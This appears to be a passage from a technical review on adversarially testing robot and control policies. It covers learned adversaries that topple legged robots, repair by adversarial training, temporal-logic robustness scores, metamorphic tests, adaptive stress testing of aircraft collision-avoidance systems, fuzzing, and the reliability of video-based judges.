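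The hardware tests took place on flat ground for safety. On simulated stairs, the adversary first turned the robot into a vulnerable position at the edge and then made it fall. With other reward weights, the adversary made the robot's body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor. Shi's group also made a simulated Unitree A1 robot fall. Its controller plans movements from a physical model instead of using a neural network, so this kind of weakness is not limited to learned controllers.

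### Repairing the controller

The researchers then trained Miki's controller further in simulation. It had a 5 per cent chance of facing an adversary that could use all three kinds of disturbance, and otherwise faced the usual random ones. They kept the chance low because the adversary causes falls so easily that too much exposure to it can make a controller overcautious.

They then trained new adversaries against the repaired controller, with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. These attacks failed in simulation and on the physical robot, even when an operator added pushes by hand. The repaired controller also kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress.

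The repair had almost no effect on normal walking. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by no more than 0.008 metres a second. Average joint torque fell by 1.76 newton-metres on rough ground and changed by less than half a newton-metre elsewhere. The wrestlers and Go programs, by contrast, lost some of their normal skill after adversarial training.

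### What a failed second attack shows

The new adversaries were trained against the repaired controller, so their failure is better evidence of its robustness than a failed rerun of the old attack would be. But the result covers only one training method, with a particular reward and set of limits. In Shi's comparison of rewards, the adversary trained on the negative of the controller's reward also failed, even though other adversaries could make the robot fall. Testing with that reward alone might have led someone to conclude that the robot was safe.

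Fixing one weakness can also leave a closely related one. In another experiment, Shi's group trained the simple controller with random pushes only within 45 degrees of the robot's forward-backward axis. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it towards one side. Further training fixed this, but a second adversary made it fall by pushing it towards the other side. After another round of training, the controller resisted pushes in both directions much better.

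Repeated attacks give stronger evidence. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) estimates each frozen policy's worst case by training adversaries against it from ten random starting points. Varying the reward would also help, since Shi and colleagues found that each training run settled on a single strategy. Their adversaries did not alter the 208 height measurements, which Shi and colleagues suspect are also vulnerable.

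New adversaries kept beating KataGo after nine rounds of training, so a repair to the robot's controller may not last either. But a lasting repair seems more achievable for the robot than for a Go program, because the robot's adversary had to stay within narrow limits, while a Go player may make any legal move.

### Do tests on other robots agree?

The closest follow-up supports Shi's results. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary against controllers for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The adversary could alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, actions and motor response. Like Shi's adversary, it was rewarded for causing falls and had a smoothness penalty. It was also penalized for each step on which it attacked, so it learned to wait for moments when the robot was vulnerable. In one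 run, it did not attack on flat ground, then made the robot fall with a few brief attacks as the robot approached some stairs.

The researchers gave the random disturbances and the adversary the same limits. The table shows how often the simulated robot completed its task.

| How the controller was trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
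| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row repeats Shi's main finding, that a controller can handle random disturbances well and still fail against an adversary with the same limits. The 95.7 per cent figure is less certain, because the researchers do not say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished controller.

They compared the two kinds of training on real terrain, with 20 trials each, but did not attack the physical robot. Adversarial training raised the success rate from 45 to 85 per cent on stairs and from 55 to 90 per cent on slopes. On grass, the rate rose from 80 to 95 per cent, which is only three more successes in 20 trials. In a different kind of test, *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a search in simulation to find tasks that also caused collisions on a real G1.

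Results for drones are more mixed. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, let an adversary change the aerodynamics of a simulated aircraft, with limits on the size and speed of the changes taken from flight data. The resulting controllers were more robust than those trained with random errors. However, Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, found that in every type of wind tested, simulated four-rotor drones performed best when trained with simple random gusts rather than more realistic wind. Performance was limited mainly by how much corrective force the drones could produce, which training cannot increase. None of these winds reacted to the drone, so the result does not contradict Shi's findings about adversaries.

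Some robots withstand disturbances that impair others. Otomo and colleagues searched for constant errors in motor torque, like those a worn motor might produce. Errors of up to 30 per cent greatly reduced the return of the simulated four-legged Ant, but errors of up to 50 per cent had no visible effect on a simulated humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid had learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training. An adversary that varied the errors over time might still succeed. Shi and colleagues point out that extreme torque failures are uncommon in practice.

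Many hardware tests still rely on disturbances that people create by hand. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) pushed and dragged a G1 humanoid, which kept or recovered its balance. *RAPTOR* (2025) rested a tool on a flying drone and fitted another with mismatched propellers. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot withstood steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 newtons and sudden ones of 85 to 100 newtons, and completed all its outdoor trials. These results don't rule out falls under adversarial testing, since Shi's simple controller also passed every standard push test before a learned adversary made it fall.

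## How can people define and understand failures in streams of numbers?

People cannot judge a list of motor torques by reading it, so testers of control policies have to define failure in advance, set rules for which failures deserve attention, and work out the causes afterwards.

### Events, returns and formulas

The simplest way to define failure is as an event, such as a fall, but this shows only whether the agent failed. People can also define failure as a drop in return, which covers everything the reward measures but can miss danger. For example, Liu's simulated car earned a higher return while breaking its safety limit.

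Many requirements also involve time. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and reach its goal within 10 seconds. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements. Let $d$ be the distance to the person and $g$ the distance to the goal, and count the goal as reached when $g$ is at most 0.2 metres. With $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually", the requirement is

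$$\varphi = G_{[0,10]}(d \ge 0.5) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,10]}(g \le 0.2)$$

The language also gives each run a score, called its robustness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the basic rules. A condition $v \ge \epsilon$ scores $v - \epsilon$, and $v \le \epsilon$ scores $\epsilon - v$. "And" takes the lower of two scores, while "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time interval and "eventually" the highest, as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) explains. The delivery robot's score is therefore

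$$\rho = \min\Big\{\min_t\,(d_t - 0.5),\;\; \max_t\,(0.2 - g_t)\Big\}$$

Here is a short run, sampled every two seconds, with all distances in metres:

| Time | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to person, $d$ | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| $d - 0.5$ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Distance to goal, $g$ | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
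| $0.2 - g$ | −4.8 | −3.8 | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The lowest value of $d - 0.5$ is 0.1 and the highest value of $0.2 - g$ is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the two, 0.1. A positive score means the run met the requirement by that margin. If the person had been 0.2 metres closer at 6 seconds, the score would have been −0.1, a failure. A robot that never left its starting point would score −4.8, no matter how far it stayed from the person.

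The margin helps an adversary search because it shows whether a change has brought the robot closer to failing. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) credits these scores with starting research into falsification by optimisation, in which an algorithm looks for inputs that push the score below zero.

The score depends only on the worst moment of a run, so a robot that passes someone once at 0.6 metres scores the same as one that follows them at that distance throughout. If a formula combines metres with degrees, the choice of units affects which condition determines the score. The name "robustness" can also mislead, since the score describes a single run, while a robust policy withstands many disturbances. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) avoids this confusion by calling the score the satisfaction value.

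### Failures that reveal nothing

A precise definition of failure can still be a bad one. Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing and defined failure as a collision. One search produced a pedestrian who almost stopped in the road and then turned sharply into the car, which gave engineers nothing to fix. The paper proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible.

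Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, put this into practice. They assigned blame with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance from each vehicle's speed, reaction time and braking. With the values that Corso's group chose, a car travelling at 10 metres a second needs

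$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 0.7 \times 9.8} \approx 7.3 \text{ metres}$$

to stop for someone standing in its path. Once a situation becomes dangerous, the car must respond properly, for instance by braking at least that hard.

The researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set fraction of the run. They sampled 1,000 sequences of pedestrian movements and sensor errors under each definition. With the original definition, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new one, the car broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

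The new definition depends on the numbers in the rules. Corso's group assumed a reaction time of zero because the simulated car had no built-in delay, an assumption that would be wrong for many real vehicles. The definition also excludes collisions in which the car obeyed the rules but a more cautious driver would have slowed down earlier.

### Tests without a known right answer

Often nobody can say what a policy should do in a particular state. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever determines if a result is correct. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around it called metamorphic testing. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the outputs from before and after the change.

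Mirror images provide a simple example. In the cart-pole task, a policy balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. *Reflex* (2026) describes the state by the pole's angle $\theta$, its angular velocity $\omega$ and the cart's velocity $v$. If the policy applies force $a$ in state $(\theta, \omega, v)$, it should apply $-a$ in state $(-\theta, -\omega, -v)$. Suppose it pushes right with 5 newtons when the pole leans 2 degrees to the right, but pushes left with only 1 newton in the mirror-image state. At least one of these responses is suspect, even if the tester doesn't know the correct force. To mirror the state of a walking robot, the tester also swaps the readings from the left and right legs.

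With such a test, Shi's group might have discovered sooner that a controller they had trained to withstand pushes to one side still fell when pushed to the other.

But a policy can behave asymmetrically without being wrong, for example by always passing an obstacle on the left when both sides are equally good. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) also notes that the robot may be unable to reach the mirrored state. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a policy is correct, since it can make the same mistake on both sides.

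*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) separates harmful asymmetries from harmless ones by checking whether the agent does better without them. The method extracts simple rules from a policy's behaviour, such as a rule for when a Pac-Man agent goes north. It then creates equivalent rules for the other directions and forces the agent to follow them. If the agent earns more reward, it had learned the right behaviour in one direction but not in another. The method found weaknesses in all eleven environments tested, six versions of Pac-Man and five driving tasks.

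Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, tested policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output motor actions. Three of their changes should leave the robot's path roughly the same:

- replacing a verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick"
- adding an object away from the target
- slightly changing the lighting

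The other two, negating the instruction and moving the target object, should alter the path. The researchers compared paths using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path while a dog walks along the other, with neither turning back.

They applied all five changes to each of 1,864 simulated runs in which the robot had completed its task, giving 9,320 pairs of runs. They also checked whether the robot reached the usual goal state in each changed run.

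| Distance threshold | Failed only the goal check | Failed only the metamorphic test | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

These totals are a poor measure of how faulty the robots were, because the researchers had based the thresholds on the distances in a preliminary analysis. About 80 per cent of those distances exceeded 0.1 metres, half exceeded 0.2 and 20 per cent exceeded 0.3. The shares of pairs that failed the metamorphic test at these thresholds were similar, at 77, 48 and 25 per cent.

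The goal check mostly caught unfinished tasks, while the metamorphic tests also revealed collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths. Adding an irrelevant object disrupted the robots most often.

### Which failures deserve attention?

Testers can easily find more failures than they have time to fix. They use several criteria to choose among them.

| Criterion | What counts | Main weakness |
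|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | Each sensor reading stays within $\epsilon$ of its true value | Allows combinations of errors that no real sensor would produce |
| Physical limits | Tilt errors stay within 3 degrees and change gradually | Treats everything within the limits as equally plausible |
| Likelihood | The disturbances are the most probable ones that cause a failure | Depends on an accurate model of the disturbances |
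| Avoidability | Another policy could have prevented the failure | Requires knowing what a better policy could do |

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses likelihood to test software that predicts an aircraft's path. In the standard version of the method, the adversary receives a reward of $\log p$ at each step, where $p$ is the probability of the disturbance it chose, and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best adversary finds the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure.

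If the errors at each step are independent and normally distributed, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log-probability by $z^2/2$ compared with no error. Ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, while a single error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8. The ten small errors are therefore $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the one large error.

The assumption of independence fails for a badly calibrated sensor. If its readings are off by one standard deviation in the same direction for 500 steps, the model assigns a penalty of 250, which makes the sequence look nearly impossible. Probabilities are also hard to assign when the adversary controls other drivers, whose decisions depend on each other.

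Likelihood does not show whether the policy was at fault. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, define a state $s$ as a bug if the policy $\pi$ is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy would be:

$$P(\pi, s) > P^*(s)$$

Calculating $P^*$ means solving the whole problem optimally, which is usually impossible. The researchers get round this by comparing $s$ with an easier state $t$, such as the same stretch of road with one car removed. If the policy crashes more often from the easier state, then

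$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t)$$

The policy therefore does worse from $t$ than the best policy would, and $t$ is a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the best policy. The method found thousands of bugs in policies for three simple games. It works best when the two states differ only slightly, because a policy that succeeds from a hard state is unlikely to fail from a much easier one. If the policy fails equally often from both, the tester learns nothing from the comparison.

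Another approach is to change the policy and repeat the failed run. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) used such changes to sort failures from sets of 15,000 simulated driving tests. Changes specific to the tested planner, the program that chooses the car's path, could have prevented about half of the failures.

### Replay and the point of no return

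To explain a failure, a tester first needs to reproduce it. Moss's group store the random seeds, the numbers that determine every random event in the simulator, so they can replay a failed run exactly. A tester can then remove one disturbance at a time and see whether the failure still happens.

It also helps to find the point of no return, the first step after which no policy could have avoided the failure. The Go expert on Wang's team did this for some of KataGo's losses. For a robot that falls at step 500, the tester can restart the simulator from step 250 without the adversary. If the robot recovers, the tester tries step 375 next, and otherwise step 125. About nine restarts narrow the change from recovery to failure down to a single step.

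These restarts show only when the tested policy could no longer recover, and a better controller might have recovered from a later step. Each successful recovery proves that the failure was still avoidable at that step, so trying several controllers gives a better estimate of when it became unavoidable. The original mistake may also have come before that point. For example, a car may be unable to stop in time because it accelerated ten seconds earlier.

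A policy's own value estimates are a poor substitute for this test. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) examines the common idea that a state is critical if the best action has a much higher estimated value than the average action. This measure misses states just before an unavoidable crash, where every action is about equally bad. It also flags a car that is safely following another with traffic on both sides, because changing lanes or speeding up would cause a crash.

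Du and Driggs-Campbell instead had people label states from a simulated motorway as safe or dangerous, then trained a classifier on the labels and rewarded the adversary for reaching dangerous states. In one of two test set-ups, this raised the median share of a failed run spent breaking the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules from 21 to 32 per cent. The method relies on people recognising danger, which is easier for traffic than for joint angles.

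### Grouping similar failures

An adversary that finds 1,000 failures may have found the same one 1,000 times. To measure how much two failures differ, Corso's group divided each path into $n$ segments, calculated the average position $c^i$ in each, and took the mean distance between matching segments:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \rVert$$

The adversary earned rewards for finding failures far from those it had already found. This distance measures where events happened but not what caused them. Two collisions can follow almost the same path even if a sensor error caused one and late braking caused the other.

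People can group at least a sample of failures by cause. Valle's group showed videos of 192 failures to two experts, who described each one in their own words. This took each expert about an hour and a half, or 28 seconds per failure. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into problems with manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. At the same speed, describing all 7,899 failures would have taken one expert about 62 hours.

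A plausible description of a recurring failure may still be wrong, so *ProbeAgent* (2026) treats it as a hypothesis. It compares failures that fit the description with others that do not, then creates a new test to see whether the same error recurs.

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) applies a similar standard to methods that explain agents' behaviour. The researchers introduce faults into training and check whether the explanations help someone repair them. In one case, they lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so a reward three steps away counts for only 2.7 per cent of an immediate one, and the agent settles for small treasures nearby. An explanation that only sounds convincing would not help anyone find this fault. Measurements from inside the network can also mislead. Gleave's group found that harmless opponents produced unusual activations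 too.

### How reliable are video judges?

Simulators can provide the exact position of everything, but on real robots the evidence is often just a video, and even trained people disagree about what they see. *RoboGaze* (2026) had robotics-trained annotators label computer-generated videos of robots. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on the exact type of failure than on its general category.

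Watching thousands of videos is slow, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge whether a robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 robot-arm attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so random guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, though newer models may do better.

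The models did well when they could judge success from an object's movement, but badly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. On assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60. An analysis of one model's reasoning showed that the model tended to default to success when the evidence was unclear, and longer reasoning did not help. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's score by only about two percentage points.

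Other judges make the opposite mistake and take some successes for failures. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human labels on 100 real robot videos, half of them successes. The model agreed with the labels on 78 videos, correctly identifying 90 per cent of the failures but only 66 per cent of the successes. A tester therefore has to check each judge against human labels before relying on it.

Training a judge can help on familiar robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on 268 new attempts by the same model of robot as in the training data. For robots and laboratories not in the training data, Chen instead measured the chance that the judge rates a random success above a random failure. This was 0.890, slightly below the model's 0.900 before this training.

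Even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 runs are failures, and a judge correctly classifies 77 per cent of failures and 77 per cent of successes. It will flag 77 real failures and 2,277 successful runs, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms will be real. With an accuracy of 95.2 per cent, this rises to about 17 per cent.

### A contest between people and an adversary

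People might also find failures by attacking a policy themselves. To test this, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated four-legged robot. The robot used the simpler of their two main controllers, which had not been trained against random pushes. The volunteers could use joysticks to push the robot as hard as the adversary could in the push tests and to override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes to try after learning the controls.

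Only three succeeded. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers trained an adversary that had no access to the joint readings and could change its output only five times a second.

| Attacker | Average time until the robot fell | Average roll rate during the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

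The result suggests that a short manual test can easily miss a serious weakness, even when the testers understand robots. A manufacturer relying on any one of these volunteers would most likely have concluded that the controller was safe.

But the comparison does not show that people are bad at finding weaknesses in general. The 1.38 seconds exclude the adversary's training, during which it could learn from repeated falls, while the volunteers had only five minutes to find an attack and carry it out. They worked separately and could not build on each other's discoveries or use software to analyse the robot's movements. The contest also covered only one simple controller in simulation. It counted only falls, but a person might notice dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to include in the adversary's reward.

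People and adversaries can also work together. For example, a Go expert learned to beat KataGo by studying an adversary's games. Shi's group did not test whether volunteers would do better after watching the group's adversary topple the robot.

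## How can testers search for failures that build up over many steps?

An adversary that can choose among ten disturbances at each of 50 steps has $10^{50}$ possible sequences. A simulator that ran a billion sequences a second would need about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years to try them all. A well-trained policy survives almost all of these sequences. A tester who checks only whether the policy failed also can't distinguish a run that nearly ended in a crash from one that never came close.

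*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three goals. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such sequence. The third goal is to estimate how often the system fails, which requires statistics as well as search.

### Adaptive stress testing

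Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and its use on an aircraft collision avoidance system. The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of the failure event and a model $p(x \mid s)$ of how probable each disturbance $x$ is in state $s$. An adversary then chooses a disturbance at every step and learns by reinforcement learning from this reward:

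$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus, which can be zero. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to a failure, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. For a run that ends in a failure, the return is

$$G = R_E + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

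The product is the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so the failure with the highest return is also the most probable one. This is true only without discounting, because a discount factor below one gives later disturbances less weight than earlier ones.

### A three-step example

Suppose a robot takes three steps, and at each one it may receive no push (probability 0.70), a light push (0.29) or a hard push (0.01). It falls if it receives three light pushes or a single hard one. The bonus is zero, and the miss distance is how many degrees the robot's tilt stayed below the angle at which it falls.

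| Pushes | Result | Probability | Sum of logs | Final reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none, none | Upright, 20° to spare | 0.343 | −1.07 | −20 | −21.07 |
| Light, light, none | Upright, 5° to spare | 0.059 | −2.83 | −5 | −7.83 |
| None, none, hard | Falls | 0.005 | −5.32 | 0 | −5.32 |
| Light, light, light | Falls | 0.024 | −3.71 | 0 | −3.71 |

Three light pushes are about five times as likely as the hard push and earn the highest return. The second row shows why the miss distance is useful. Two light pushes don't make the robot fall, but they earn a much better return than no pushes, so the adversary learns that it is getting closer to a fall.

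The penalty for a run without a failure must outweigh any possible gain in probability. If the tester in the example measured tilt in radians, 20 degrees would become 0.35, and the run without any pushes would have a return of −1.42, the best in the table. The adversary would then learn to do nothing. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, which tests a car at a pedestrian crossing, uses a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian.

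### Random seeds as actions

Many simulators hide their internal state, so the adversary cannot observe it or set the disturbances directly. Lee's group received the collision avoidance software as a compiled program with hidden memory, so they had the adversary choose random seeds instead.

At each step, the adversary passes a seed to the simulator, which uses it to draw a disturbance from the usual probability model. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred and, at the end of the run, the miss distance. The list of seeds so far takes the place of the hidden state, because replaying them from the start always reproduces the same state.

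The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the method that KataGo uses to look ahead. Seeds with nearby numbers, such as 7 and 8, have unrelated effects, so the adversary can only keep track of which seeds worked. There are far too many seeds to try each one repeatedly, so the search limits how many it tries at each point in the tree. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the search tries about 25 seeds in its first 100 visits to a point and uses the other visits to explore what follows from those seeds.

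A replay will reproduce a failure only if all the simulator's randomness comes from the seeds, which is not always possible. In CARLA, a popular driving simulator, other cars take random directions at junctions, and Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, knew of no way to control this completely.

Another drawback is that a seed always produces some noise, which makes a path look less likely over a long run. In the tests at the pedestrian crossing, a neural network that set the disturbances directly found likelier collisions than the tree search, with fewer simulator steps. But that network needed access to the simulator's state and had to be trained from scratch for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced it with a recurrent network that receives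 only the starting conditions and its own previous action. A single network could then cover a range of situations, with the car starting between about 26 and 44 metres from the crossing.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which a US standards body accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

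The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The probabilities came from a statistical model based on radar recordings of US airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. Each run lasted up to 50 one-second steps.

The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near collisions in 18 encounters. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs each, they found near collisions in 25. These figures are not failure rates, because the encounters started in dangerous positions and the adversary was trying to cause a near collision.

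Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, the system told one of two aircraft to climb, but they crossed in altitude before the pilot responded. The aircraft therefore began its climb from below the other one. The system later reversed the instruction, but the correction came too late because of the pilot's delay. No single action in this sequence was a failure, and a test of isolated situations could easily have missed the problem.

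The most useful result came from the encounters with three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system gave them all the same vertical speed. They then flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

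Lee's group also compared the search with random sampling, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

Moss and colleagues later adapted the method to test flight software that needs a complete flight plan and so could not respond step by step. Their adversary built each plan one waypoint at a time and ran the software only when the plan was complete. It found more failures than random sampling did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. It also outperformed the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts random sampling towards the most promising inputs. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships.

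### Failures that only the new system has

A developer who replaces an old system often wants to know whether the new one has introduced new failures. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators with the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old. The adversary receives a bonus if the new system fails and an equal penalty if the old one does. If there is no failure, its reward decreases by the new system's miss distance and increases by the old system's. It therefore looks for situations that are dangerous with the new system and safe with the old one. As before, the reward also includes the log-probabilities of both runs.

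Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, then swapped the two systems.

| | Failures with ACAS X only | Failures with TCAS only |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions found | 28 | 39 |
| Different starting encounters | 10 | 22 |

The number of starting encounters is the more informative figure, because the search kept the ten best paths from each encounter and some of those paths may have been nearly identical. The result agrees with conventional simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent.

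ACAS X, the newer system, gives its warnings later. This avoids many unnecessary alarms but sometimes makes it do worse than the older system. In one failure, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, and the late warning left too little time to level off.

TCAS had problems with reversing its instructions. In one encounter, it gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. It then reversed the instructions, but the pilots took time to respond, so the aircraft crossed twice more and nearly collided on the third crossing.

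Once the two systems give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour. Part of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots rather than the systems. A tester could check this by replaying the same pilot actions with both systems where that makes sense.

### Searching with formulas and trees

Falsification does not need a probability model. It often uses an optimisation algorithm to push a signal temporal logic score below zero. For example, simulated annealing makes random changes to the disturbances and keeps those that lower the score. To avoid getting stuck too early, it also keeps some changes that raise the score, but fewer as the search goes on.

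Falsification usually treats the disturbances as one long list of numbers. With three numbers per step and 50 steps, the algorithm has to adjust 150 numbers at once. Lee and colleagues object that this ignores the order of events, whereas a tree search can keep a promising first half of a run and try many endings. Falsification also tends to find the most severe violation instead of the most likely one.

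Rescaling the variables can stop those with the largest values from dominating the score, but the tester has to know each variable's range. Corso and colleagues describe an alternative that scores each variable separately and learns during the search which score to try to lower.

Another approach, the rapidly-exploring random tree, comes from robot path planning. The algorithm picks a random point in the space of possible states, finds the nearest state it has already reached, and looks for a disturbance that moves the system from that state towards the point. Repeating this spreads the search across the states the system can reach, even without a reward to guide it.

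To do this, the tester must be able to restart the simulator from any state and measure the distance between two states. Measuring distance is simple for positions on a map but much harder for a walking robot, because it isn't obvious whether a difference of 5 degrees in tilt is larger or smaller than a difference of half a metre per second in speed.

### Starting close to danger

A tester can shorten the search by starting near a possible failure. If the adversary controls only the last ten of 50 steps, the number of sequences falls from $10^{50}$ to $10^{10}$. The aircraft tests similarly started with aircraft on course for a near collision. However, the chosen starting state might never occur in practice. Lee's group found one near collision that began with the aircraft in such an odd position that they were unsure whether it was reachable.

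The adversary can also search for dangerous states itself. Du and Driggs-Campbell let it choose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight cars nearest to the tested car, which gives 390,625 combinations per step. They had no good model of how probable each combination was, so they based the reward on their classifier of dangerous states. The classifier evaluates each state several times, and if its answers vary widely, the reward depends more on the distance to the car ahead. The method can find failures without a probability model, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

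### Fuzzing and a failed replication

Fuzzing is a software testing method that makes random changes to inputs and keeps the promising ones. Pang and colleagues adapted it to policies in 2022 with a program called MDPFuzz. It changes only the starting state, then lets the policy run without interference. The program works as follows:

1. It runs the policy from many random starting states and stores these states in a pool.
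2. It gives each state a sensitivity score, which is how much the total reward changes when the state changes slightly.
3. It picks a state from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, changes it at random and runs the policy again.
4. If the policy fails, it records the failure. Otherwise, it adds the new state to the pool if the reward fell or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.

The check for unfamiliar states was the main innovation, and Pang's group reported that it helped them find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce this result and found serious bugs in the published code. In one test environment, the pool stored the final states of runs instead of their starting states. As a result, many new tests began when the run was already over.

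After fixing the bugs, they found that a simpler version without the check did better in three of the four original environments. They then rewrote the program from scratch and tested it in seven environments, where the simpler version always found at least as many failures as the version with the check. It found 175 per cent more in ACAS Xu, a related collision avoidance system for drones. In most environments, the check also took more time than running the policy.

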